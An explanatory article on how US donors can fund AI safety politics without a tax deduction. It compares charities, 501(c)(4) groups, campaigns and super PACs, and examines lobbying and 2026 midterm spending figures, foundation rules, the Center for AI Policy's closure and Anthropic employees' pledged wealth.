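# Political money for AI safety without a tax deduction: why it is scarce and how donors decide whether to give it

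## What each kind of money can pay for

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, partly through technical research and partly through rules for the companies that build it. In the United States, private donors pay for much of this work. They can usually deduct gifts to research institutes and other charities from their taxable income, but gifts to lobbying groups, candidates and political committees are non-deductible money. Most money for AI safety goes to charities. Some people in the field think this leaves the political work underfunded, and they urge donors to give up the deduction and pay for politics instead.

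Such a donor must deal with two federal agencies. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides whether a gift lowers the donor's taxes, and it classifies recipients by the section of the tax code that exempts them: 501(c)(3) for charities, 501(c)(4) for "social welfare" groups, and 527 for campaigns and political committees. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the limits on who may give to an election and how much. The two sets of rules differ, so the IRS treats a candidate's campaign and a super PAC much the same, while the FEC treats them in nearly opposite ways.

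### One gift of $10,000

Suppose an American engineer gives $10,000 to a 501(c)(3) charity. The charity receives the full amount, and the engineer can generally deduct it by itemizing, which means listing individual deductions instead of taking the flat standard one. Under the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025), the deduction usually cannot exceed 60% of the donor's adjusted gross income, but no rule limits the size of the gift. A charity can take money from almost anyone, and the IRS mentions the general public, government agencies, corporations and private foundations as ordinary sources. Charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names.

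The charity can use the money for research, teaching, public advocacy and some lobbying, which means trying to influence particular legislation. The IRS warns that a charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax-exempt status. According to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, charities are absolutely banned from intervening in election campaigns, whether by giving money to a campaign or by making a spoken endorsement in the charity's name. A charity may still host a candidates' forum or register voters, as long as this does not favour a candidate, even unintentionally.

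Public First Action, an advocacy group backed by the AI company Anthropic, is a 501(c)(4) group. It too could accept the full $10,000, but the engineer would generally get no charitable deduction, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. (A business can sometimes deduct such a payment as an ordinary expense, but that doesn't help someone who gives out of conviction.) In return, the group has much more freedom. The tax code requires it to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, but the IRS interprets "exclusively" as "primarily". Lobbying on the group's own issues counts as social welfare, so it can be the group's main activity. The group may also do some election work, as long as that isn't its main activity, but it may owe tax on what it spends.

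An incorporated 501(c)(4) group may not give to a federal candidate, but it may give to a super PAC. Its donors are more anonymous than donors to political committees, and the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* gives this as one possible reason why such groups have moved into campaign work. The anonymity is also why some people call them "dark money" groups, and people disagree about whether donors should be able to remain anonymous.

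The engineer might prefer to help a candidate directly. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was the main author of the RAISE Act, a state law on transparency and safety at the largest AI developers, and he ran for Congress in the 2026 elections. His campaign could accept at most $7,000 of the engineer's $10,000, counting both the primary and the general election. The FEC raised the limit from $3,300 to $3,500 per election for 2025–26, according to *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), by the law firm Covington. The engineer cannot give the other $3,000 to a friend to pass on to the campaign. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute* gives almost exactly that case as an example of an illegal gift in another person's name.

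Campaigns also face a list of forbidden sources. Corporations are on it, incorporated charities and other nonprofits included, along with labour unions, federal contractors and foreign nationals. Green card holders may give, but the FEC counts other immigrants as foreign nationals, so an AI researcher who lives in California on a temporary work visa cannot give to a campaign or to any political committee. Those who do give leave a trace. The FEC lists individual donors once their gifts reach $200 in total, as Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* notes, and the filings also carry the donor's employer. (Transformer is a news publication on AI, and its main donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work.)

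A traditional political action committee, or PAC, collects gifts from many people and passes money on to candidates. One person can give a PAC $5,000 a year. To give $10,000, the engineer would need two calendar years or two unaffiliated PACs, because affiliated ones share a single limit. A PAC may give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $5,000 once it qualifies as a "multicandidate" committee. Anthropic announced its own PAC, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Its money comes from employees, because a company may not put its own funds into a traditional PAC.

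A super PAC has no such limit. It can take the full $10,000, or any other sum, from people, corporations and unions, though not from foreign nationals or federal contractors, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a nonconnected PAC*. But it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The best-known super PAC in AI policy is Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation of AI. The writer Scott Alexander reported on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, each put up $50 million for it. Matching either sum with gifts to a single candidate would take more than 7,100 people, each giving the $7,000 maximum.

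The table compares the five recipients. Its entries on tax and permitted activities follow an IRS comparison chart, and its caps come from the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*.

| Recipient | Deductible? | Cap on one person's gift, 2025–26 | Donor on the public record? | Who may give | What the money can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Yes | None | Generally no | Almost anyone, including companies and foundations | Research, education, public advocacy, some lobbying; no election work |
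| 501(c)(4) group | No | None | Generally no | Almost anyone, but foreign money may not fund election work | Lobbying without limit, public advocacy, some election work |
| Candidate's campaign | No | $3,500 per election; $7,000 for primary and general | Yes, from $200 | Citizens, green card holders, partnerships, traditional committees | The candidate's own staff, events and advertising |
| Traditional political committee | No | $5,000 a year | Yes, from $200 | Citizens, green card holders, partnerships, other committees | Capped gifts to candidates, other election work |
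| Super PAC | No | None | Yes, from $200 | As for a traditional committee, plus corporations and unions | Independent election spending; no gifts to candidates |

The FEC adjusts the $3,500 limit for inflation in odd-numbered years, and the current figure applies only through the election of November 3, 2026. The FEC does not adjust the $5,000 limit for traditional committees.

### Hard money and outside spending

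Political professionals call gifts to a candidate's campaign "hard money." Spending by super PACs and other groups independent of the campaign is "outside spending," commonly called "soft money." Campaigns want both but prioritize hard money.

The main reason is that a campaign controls how its own money is spent. It can hire organizers, hold rallies and run the message its staff think will work. A super PAC has to guess what would help, because it isn't allowed to ask the campaign. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI and has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that outside help can also backfire, because a candidate can't stop an independent group from making a stupid mistake. Transformer also reports that a significant portion of super PAC money goes to high staff salaries, but gives no figure. Steinhauser would still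 like a fully funded campaign to have two, three or four million dollars of friendly outside advertising on top.

Hard money is also more difficult to raise. One billionaire can supply any amount of outside spending, while hard money has to come from many donors, ideally fairly rich ones. As Alexander points out, a supporter who sends $25 gives 1/280th as much as one who gives the $7,000 maximum. A few hundred well-paid and committed people can therefore matter more to a congressional campaign than thousands of small donors. Employees of AI companies fit that description. In FEC filings up to the end of March 2026, Transformer found that the median single gift from an Anthropic employee was $3,500, the legal limit for one election. Bores had received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, which would take at least 27 donors even if all of them gave the maximum.

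Even a politician who is certain to win has a use for hard money. Under FEC rules, a campaign can transfer unlimited sums to its party's committees and give up to $2,000 per election to another candidate. Political consultants told Alexander that members of Congress in safe seats do this to build goodwill, which they later use to get leadership posts. They cannot pass along a super PAC's advertisements in this way.

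Steinhauser speaks from experience as a working strategist. Alexander relied on unnamed consultants, and his post, published the day Bores entered the race, asked readers to donate to Bores. Still, the two agree, and the legal restrictions on super PACs suggest the same preference. Neither man measures how many more votes a dollar of hard money wins than a dollar of outside spending.

Hard money comes in donations of $7,000 or less, so someone has to persuade many people to give to the same recipient. Two people who do this in AI safety are Eric Neyman, a researcher who published an appeal for donations to Bores, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on gifts to politicians and political committees.

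### Money that is already inside a charity

The engineer in the example has cash in a bank account and can send it to any of the five recipients. Many large donors have already committed part of their money to charity through one of two arrangements.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a 501(c)(3) charity, called the sponsor. According to the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *What are donor-advised funds?*, the donor irrevocably transfers cash, stock or other assets and takes the deduction immediately. The sponsor then has legal control of the money, the IRS says, and the donor can only advise on where it goes.

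A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) organization that typically gets its money from a single family or company. Most private foundations make grants instead of running their own programmes. The absolute ban on campaign work applies to them as it does to any other charity.

Neither arrangement lets a donor later give the same money to a campaign. If the engineer had put the $10,000 into a donor-advised fund last year, none of it could go to Bores now. Professional grantmakers and advisers influence where much of the money from larger donations goes. Coefficient Giving is the biggest in AI safety. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and also makes grants, is often mentioned too.

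### Charities that do advocacy

The tax categories "c3" and "c4" depend on lobbying and election work, and much advocacy involves neither. People in the field often mistakenly use the terms as shorthand for research and advocacy, which can cost a donor money.

A charity that wants the government to test powerful AI systems before companies release them may publish a study of the risks, buy advertisements warning the public that such systems could escape human control, and press a federal agency to adopt a testing rule. The IRS allows all of this because it puts no limit on public advocacy unrelated to legislation or candidates, and its definition of legislation excludes the actions of executive and administrative bodies. If the charity asks its readers to call their senators about a particular bill, it is lobbying, which it may do only to a limited extent. It may not ask them to vote for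 the bill's sponsor, because charities are barred from campaigning for candidates.

Several AI safety charities are well toward the advocacy end of this range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute now argues publicly for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and PauseAI US campaigns for a pause. Both are 501(c)(3) organizations, so gifts to them are deductible. Other organizations have two legal entities so that donors can choose between the deduction and wider freedom to lobby. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a charity and a separate Action Fund. The shorthand is also wrong about 501(c)(4) groups, which can publish research in support of the bills they want.

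A donor who wants to pay for public persuasion can therefore often keep the deduction. Giving it up makes sense only for election campaigning, which a charity cannot do, and for sustained lobbying, because a charity can lobby only in small amounts. Labeling all grants to charities "research" can also distort comparisons of funding, because the total includes advocacy groups such as PauseAI US.

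## Checking how scarce the money is

In 2025 the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government, while the largest 501(c)(4) group working on AI safety spent $310,000. Arguments for giving up the deduction usually start with these two figures, which at face value mean the industry outspent the group by more than 300 to one. An appeal published in 2026 used them to urge donors to give less to charities and more to politics.

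Political money can be scarce relative to what opponents spend, what the same donors give to research, or what existing groups need to carry out their plans. Lobbying and elections draw on partly different donors, so one may have plenty of money while the other is short.

### Two lobbying figures

Federal law requires quarterly lobbying reports. Lobbying firms report what each client pays them, and organizations with lobbyists on staff report what they spend, both rounded to the nearest $10,000. Each report lists the subjects of the lobbying but gives only one total. If a chipmaker lobbied on AI, tariffs and taxes, its report wouldn't show how much it spent on AI. The reports also generally leave out advertising to the public and lobbying of state governments.

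The $100 million figure seems to come from a tally of fees paid to outside lobbying firms, and it doesn't appear in any single filing. Those firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025, a pace that would bring the full year to about $123 million. Because the reports don't split the money by subject, a tally like this probably includes the whole fee of any client that listed AI among its concerns. It would also include fees from Anthropic and any other company that lobbies for some regulation.

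But a count of outside firms misses the lobbyists whom companies employ directly. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that eight of the largest technology, AI and social media companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. That averages about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session, and this daily average is slightly more than the safety group spent all year. But the $36 million covers everything those companies lobby about. Adding it to the $92 million would also count some money twice, because a company's own report includes what it pays outside firms.

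The $310,000 figure is much narrower, covering only what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Other groups, including the AI Policy Network and Americans for Responsible Innovation, lobby on the same issues, and the Action Fund may not be the largest. Americans for Responsible Innovation received a single grant of $3 million in 2024, nearly ten times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying the next year.

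The 300-to-one ratio compares a whole industry with one group. The eight companies in Issue One's count averaged $4.5 million each in six months, a rate of about $9 million a year, so the average company outspent the Action Fund by about 29 to one. If ten safety groups had each spent as much as the Action Fund, the industry would still have outspent them all together by more than 30 to one. These figures are rough, but it is hard to think of a correction that would close the gap, and the claim that this money is scarce holds up for lobbying in 2025.

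Money may be less scarce in 2026. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action reached $40 million in July, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. The gifts cannot be used for elections, so they are available for lobbying and public advocacy. They total about 130 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025, but it isn't clear how much has gone to lobbyists rather than to advertising and staff.

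### Grants to research and grants to politics

The appeal also compared political money with research money. MATS, a charitable fellowship programme for safety researchers, received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving, and FAR.AI, a research charity, raised more than $30 million from several funders.

The appeal also describes a search of Coefficient Giving's public database, which found 158 grants made in 2025 from its fund for advanced AI. Only three looked like policy work. They went to RAND, a large policy research institute, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good, for a policy fellowship. None of the three recipients could lobby on a large scale or take part in campaigns. The search found only one notable grant to a 501(c)(4) group, the $3 million given to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

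The author had searched for the word "policy", which missed many grants. A commenter pointed to at least five other policy grants of more than $1 million each in 2025, to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, GovAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The author accepted the correction but replied that all five recipients still seemed to be charities. Coefficient Giving also labels the entries on the page "featured grants", so it may have made others that it does not list there. The count of three is clearly wrong as a measure of Coefficient Giving's policy spending, but the narrower finding that very few of its published grants go to 501(c)(4) groups has held up so far.

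Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate for AI safety, doubts that tax status has much to do with the scarcity. He thinks most large funders avoid funding public advocacy about the risk of human extinction, whoever does it. He names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, as an exception. He argues that advocacy charities such as PauseAI US and Palisade are therefore short of money too, and that of those he listed, only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might not be.

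The appeal's author agreed that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than tax category. But advocacy charities can take money from private foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching programmes, while 501(c)(4) groups mostly can't. The author therefore concluded that the shortage is worst among 501(c)(4) groups. Dickens accepted that these groups have a legal disadvantage but saw no obvious sign that it explains who is short of money in practice.

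Neither of them offered budgets to support the claim, and the author admitted not knowing whether foundations fund advocacy charities. So the author has shown that these charities could draw on more sources, while Dickens's claim is about what they actually receive. If Dickens is right, a donor can relieve part of the shortage with a tax-deductible gift. Dickens also warned that his description might be out of date within a year.

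### Election money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. On the industry side, Leading the Future passed money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. Late in the campaign the network added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres. On the safety side, Public First similarly had Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. The industry network also includes Build American AI, and the safety network includes Public First Action, both 501(c)(4) groups that don't publish their donors.

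The easiest figures to compare are independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against particular candidates, which super PACs must report to the FEC within a day or two during a campaign. By late November the industry network had spent $37.3 million across 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on FEC filings. On the safety side, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) gives $18.49 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC by December 1, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) gives $7.88 million for its Republican counterpart, for a total of $26.4 million.

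The ratio between the two sides depends heavily on the date. The April figures below come from Transformer, which sorted AI-focused super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The July figures come from Citation Needed's *Networks*.

| Date in 2026 | Industry-backed spending | Safety-backed spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | $8.2 million | $3.6 million | 2.3 to 1 |
| July | $24.7 million | $20.8 million | 1.2 to 1 |
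| Late November to December 1 | $37.3 million | $26.4 million | 1.4 to 1 |

The safety side nearly caught up by July because it spent heavily on the Bores primary in June, which took more than half of its independent expenditures for the year.

Both networks also spent money that these figures leave out. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published after the election, reports that Leading the Future spent "at least $54 million" and Public First more than $63 million, though the second figure is the group's own. Part of the difference is the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, because state races don't count as federal expenditures. Another part is the $3 million that Public First gave to another committee, which supported Scott Wiener in California, according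 to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Most of the gap between Public First's $63 million and the $26.4 million in the filings remains unexplained.

So the industry network spent about 40% more according to the filings, and somewhat less if both totals in the NDTV Profit report are right. Either difference is much smaller than the gap in lobbying. The safety side was not short of election money in 2026 compared with its direct opponent.

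Fundraising is harder to compare because much of the safety money passes through a group that does not disclose its donors. The industry's lead committee had taken in $75.98 million by October 14, according to Libnanews' reading of its FEC summary. Small outside gifts to Think Big and American Mission bring the total for the network's super PACs to about $77 million.

The three safety super PACs took in about $30 million by the end of September, excluding transfers between them. About $24 million came from their parent, Public First Action. Anthropic barred its gift from use in federal elections, so other donors must have supplied that $24 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* applied the same reasoning in April, when the sum was at least $5.5 million. Whoever they are, these donors put tens of millions of dollars into elections without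 a charitable deduction.

Public First Action itself claims much more. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's announcement at the end of June that it had raised over $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic's second $20 million came three weeks later and would take the total past $100 million. Outsiders can't yet check this because the group's tax return, which will show its total income for 2026, won't be public until 2027, and the super PACs' year-end reports aren't due until the end of January.

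Other wealthy technology donors could still change the balance. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. This spending was not mainly about AI policy, but it shows how much one industry or person can add.

Leading the Future also had money to spare, with $23.8 million still on hand in mid-October. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, and cites observers who think the groups pulled back because voters had turned against AI. If those observers are right, public opinion limited the industry network more than its budget did, and the industry could have outspent its opponents by more than the November spending shows.

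### Totals that mislead

Announced sums are often far larger than the money that arrives. In January 2026, Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* described a coming fight between a $100 million industry group and a rival hoping to raise $50 million. By April, Leading the Future claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That is nearly twice what its super PACs had reported by October. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, which does not have to disclose it, but some was never paid. For example, Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

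Another group, Innovation Council Action, was supposed to put $100 million behind President Trump's AI agenda. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record that it had spent anything directly on federal elections or given to a federal committee. The appeal for political giving contains a similar mistake, describing Meta as "spending" $65 million on super PACs. According to an anonymous online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, two dormant Meta committees held $65 million in June, while the company's other committees had spent $1.9 million.

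A single year's filings can be just as misleading, because political groups raise money early and spend it late. In 2025 Think Big took in $5.5 million and spent only $118,353, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026). By December 1, 2026, it had made $18.79 million of independent expenditures, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). The 2025 lobbying figures are limited in the same way because they predate Anthropic's gifts.

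Money that moves between related committees is easy to count twice. Leading the Future's lead committee paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which then spent it on campaigns. Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million for the industry network's fundraising appears to count $5 million twice, because Leading the Future sent that amount to Think Big in December 2025.

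A super PAC's bank balance can also understate the money available to it. At the end of June, Leading the Future held $31.5 million and the three Public First committees held about $2.1 million between them, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But the safety committees can ask Public First Action for more when they need it. In April, when the three committees had less than $3 million, Public First Action had over $50 million in cash, according to Brad Carson, one of its leaders.

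Finally, "AI industry money" can include money on both sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors. That total includes Anthropic's gifts because the Center is concerned with corporate influence in general. Someone who compared it with Public First's budget would be counting the safety side's largest known donor as an opponent.

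### Smaller groups

Public First accounts for most of the safety side's totals, but the money it raises doesn't pay for staff at other groups. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organizers founded with support from technology workers, had nearly $400,000 at the end of June. It later spent more than $1 million against two candidates, less than 5% of what the Public First committees spent.

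For small lobbying groups, the best public evidence is a list from October 2025. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, a forum user who writes as Eevee (2025) reposted Tristan Williams's notes on the finances of the groups that remained after the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety in Washington, shut down. Eevee had read Williams's account of the shutdown, which blamed donors for giving too little to advocacy.

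In the notes, the groups' need for money varies widely. Americans for Responsible Innovation had large grants from Coefficient Giving for both its charity and its 501(c)(4) work, and needed money less than others. The Future of Life Institute had a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Williams could not tell what more money would buy. Encode had two grants but was still looking for funding. The AI Policy Network, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were all asking for money.

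A group that asks for money may not be about to run out. Stein-Perlman, the adviser on political gifts, replied to Eevee that the AI Policy Network already had funding for most of 2026, but he still thought more gifts to it were worthwhile. The closure of the Center for AI Policy is stronger evidence of a shortage, though it is one case, and funders may also have had doubts about that group.

These notes predate Public First Action's fundraising and Anthropic's gifts, and no one seems to have published a similar survey since. From what is known, a modest gift is most likely to fill a funding gap at one of the smaller 501(c)(4) groups, but a donor has to check each one. Some do not take modest gifts. ControlAI, which briefs legislators on the risk of extinction, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more in 2026, so the engineer with $10,000 could not have given to it.

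## Finding which money can move into politics

Most institutions that fund AI safety research will not fund politics. The law prevents some of them from doing it. Others could legally give, but their contracts or policies keep their money in charities. Anyone raising political money needs to know which obstacle applies, because a funder can change its policy or renegotiate a contract but has to work around a law.

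### Foundations and donor-advised funds

Private foundations face the strictest rules. Under section 4945 of the tax code, a foundation owes a 20% tax on money it spends to influence legislation or an election, and a further 100% if it doesn't correct the mistake in time. Managers who knowingly approve the spending can also owe tax. So a private foundation, unlike a public charity, can do almost no lobbying of its own. It may still publish nonpartisan research about a bill, or advise a legislative committee that makes a written request.

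A foundation may give to a 501(c)(4) group for a charitable purpose, such as a public study of how AI companies test their models, if it follows a procedure called expenditure responsibility. It has to look into the group before giving, sign an agreement that rules out lobbying and election work, collect reports on how the group spends the money, and report the grant to the IRS. The group has to keep the grant in a separate fund. People in AI safety often overstate these legal limits and say that foundations can't fund 501(c)(4) groups at all. One of them estimated that foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching programmes supply about 38% of American giving, and treated all of it as closed to these groups.

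That is a lot of work for a small grant, and the money still can't pay for lobbying, which is usually the reason to choose a 501(c)(4) group. But if the group would otherwise have paid for the study itself, the grant lets it spend that money on lobbying.

Foundations can also give to public charities that do some lobbying. Under Treasury regulations, a foundation can give such a charity general support as long as the money isn't earmarked for lobbying. It can also fund a specific project, up to the amount budgeted for work other than lobbying. If a charity plans a $200,000 project on AI testing and expects to spend $40,000 of that on lobbying, a foundation can give up to $160,000. The charity must also stay within its own lobbying limit. Most public charities can choose a sliding scale that lets a charity spending $1 million a year put up to $175,000 into lobbying and caps even the largest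 at $1 million. A million dollars could pay for several lobbyists, but it would take dozens of large charities to lobby on the scale of the AI industry.

The rules for donor-advised funds are similar. Under section 4966 of the tax code, the sponsor owes a 20% tax if it makes a grant from such a fund to an individual. It owes the same tax on a grant to a 501(c)(4) group unless the grant has a charitable purpose and the sponsor exercises expenditure responsibility. A sponsor could therefore make the same kind of restricted grant as a foundation. Many don't offer this, because checking each group takes time and most account holders are content to choose among public charities. Since this is a business policy, a donor can ask for an exception or move the account to a more flexible sponsor.

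Contracts can also be stricter than the law. An activist who led protests for a pause in AI development applied to Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. Manifund could legally fund the activist's advocacy as long as such work wasn't a substantial part of what it funded, but its standard contract allowed only the activities of a 501(c)(3) charity. Manifund agreed to write a different contract.

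A donor who has money both inside and outside a charity can often avoid the problem. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example has $10,000 in a donor-advised fund and $10,000 in the bank, and usually gives cash to a research charity. The fund can make this year's research grant, which leaves the cash for a lobbying group or a candidate. Two people might try a similar swap, in which one covers the other's charitable gifts in exchange for a political gift, but this is legally risky. The tax code penalizes donors who get more than an incidental benefit from a fund's grant, and it is illegal to pay someone back for a campaign gift.

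### Employers and foreign donors

Companies usually choose to limit employer matching to charities, partly because they can deduct those gifts. No law requires this limit, so an employee can ask for 501(c)(4) groups to be added. But a company that matched an employee's gift to a candidate would be making an illegal corporate contribution. It could match a gift to a super PAC unless it was a federal contractor. Contractors can't give company money, but their employees may still give their own.

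The law restricts foreign donors only in elections. They may not give to federal, state or local races, even indirectly, such as through a 501(c)(4) group that passes the money to a super PAC. FEC rules also forbid foreign nationals from taking part in decisions about election spending. This affects AI safety because many of its researchers and grantmakers are not American. For example, a British adviser at an American group may help plan its research but may not help choose which candidates it supports.

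However, foreign donors may pay for lobbying and public education, and some have less reason than Americans to prefer charities. Someone who pays tax only in Britain usually gets no tax relief for giving directly to an American charity, so they lose none by giving to an American lobbying group instead.

### Individuals who want the deduction

For a US citizen or permanent resident with ordinary savings, the main obstacle to political giving is the loss of the tax deduction, which they can choose to accept. Those who take the standard deduction have little to lose. Some people with much more to lose have also given. According to Transformer, six people had given directly to the Public First super PACs by April 2026, including Jan Leike, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen said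 he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending, and that Leading the Future had motivated him in particular.

Personal money can also move quickly. Public First Action announced that it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending, Axios reported. Foundations rarely act that fast. A person who works on AI safety communications complained in 2026 that good projects often wait three to six months for a grant decision, which is longer than many campaigns can wait.

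### Why large funders hold back

Several large funders could support more political work than they do. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy reviewed the grants that AI safety funders had published by 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported several 501(c)(4) groups, and the Future of Life Institute had recently funded Encode. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, excluded such groups. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, seemed never to have supported one. Longview Philanthropy listed no such grants either, but it doesn't publish most of what it funds. These differences suggest that funders' own policies limit their political giving at least as much as the law does.

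The cautious funders have good reasons. Failed lobbying can leave the cause worse off, whereas a failed research project usually wastes only money. A clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into an issue that one party supports and the other opposes. A badly written law could be hard to undo, because Congress fully repeals less than one law per two-year term on average. The director of the Center for AI Policy guessed that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a poor meeting may also use up time that a better group needed.

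Funders also find it hard to tell good lobbying from bad. Much of the work depends on private conversations, and a group can't publish what a senator's aide said in confidence. If a bill passes, many people claim credit. A grantmaker with a staff of researchers may reasonably doubt its own ability to judge lobbying and set a high bar for funding it.

A large funder has more to lose from a mistake than a private donor does, because a scandal at one political group can embarrass every charity the funder supports. The field saw how this can happen when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major political donor, collapsed. Coefficient Giving has the further difficulty that its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have since moved that stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's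 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Even so, opponents could easily describe a large political grant from Coefficient Giving as help for Anthropic.

These are good reasons to choose political groups carefully and keep some distance between them and research charities, but weaker reasons for the whole field to stay out of politics. The AI industry lobbies whether or not safety groups do, and AI entered the 2026 midterm campaigns regardless of what cautious funders wanted. Many of the reasons also apply much less to an engineer giving $10,000, who has no other grantees whose reputations could suffer. But lobbying groups are harder for small donors to judge, because they usually have less access to well-informed people.

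### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was the kind of group that institutions find hardest to fund. It was a 501(c)(4) that urged Congress to pass strong laws against catastrophic risks from AI. Its main proposal was a licensing system in which independent auditors would evaluate advanced AI models. It also drafted narrower bills on subjects such as cybersecurity and whistleblower protection. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and gave eight briefings, which over 150 staffers attended. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

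The same former employee who reviewed the grants also wrote an unusually frank account of the closure, admitting that the group's staff don't really know how much they achieved. Congressional offices accepted the group's edits to draft bills in three cases, and three offices quoted its endorsements in press releases. The group was the only listed endorser of a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which the former employee considered one of the most important AI-related biosecurity bills of 2024. This is decent evidence that some offices took the group seriously, but it doesn't show that the group made AI safer.

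The former employee at first believed that funders opposed advocacy in general. Several people who knew the funding world disagreed and said the group itself was mostly to blame. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. The former employee came to accept that these mistakes mattered more than they had first seemed to, but still thought that funders held advocacy to too high a standard. The former employee counted four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts on the staff of major funders.

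The funders' reasons are known only second-hand, so it is hard to judge how much weight each explanation deserves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the group more than once, so at least one experienced grantmaker thought it was worth the money. The former employee didn't know of any funder that had turned the group down without at least a brief evaluation. None of the people consulted argued that the group had done more harm than good.

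The Center for AI Policy's legal form probably made it more fragile, though tax law alone did not close it, since a grantmaker that wanted to fund it found a way. Most of the institutions that a charity can turn to after losing a grant were not available to it, so it had to quickly find individuals willing to give without a deduction. Its closure shows how a few institutional decisions can end a 501(c)(4) group that lacks a broad base of individual donors, but one case is not enough to tell whether funders are too cautious in general.

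### Why new AI wealth may not end the shortage

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Many of its 5,300 employees are becoming millionaires, and a good number of them care about AI safety, so one might expect political groups to soon have all the money they can use.

But much of the new wealth is already promised to charity. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme for pledging shares to charitable causes, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company matches longer-serving employees' pledges three to one and newer employees' pledges one to one. At one point it limited the match for new hires to 25% of an employee's stock grant. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion at a price of $95 a share. If both estimates are right,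 about two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-to-one match.

The match gives employees a strong reason to choose charity. Under the older terms, a pledge of $10,000 in stock sends $40,000 to charities. If the same employee sells the stock and gives the money to a super PAC, the company adds nothing.

Most of this money has been promised but not yet given. Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares for its matching obligations on pledges made before September 30, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The final amount depends on the share price and on whether employees keep their pledges. Some of the stock will go into donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement, so it could stay there for years. Nobody seems to have published how much has already reached such funds.

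Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Many have to wait until the spring of 2027 to sell or give away most of the rest. The wait can last up to 180 days, which would end it in mid-May, and the founders may have to wait until November. The money came too late for the 2026 midterms and won't help a lobbying group that has to pay salaries in January 2027, but it should arrive well before the 2028 elections.

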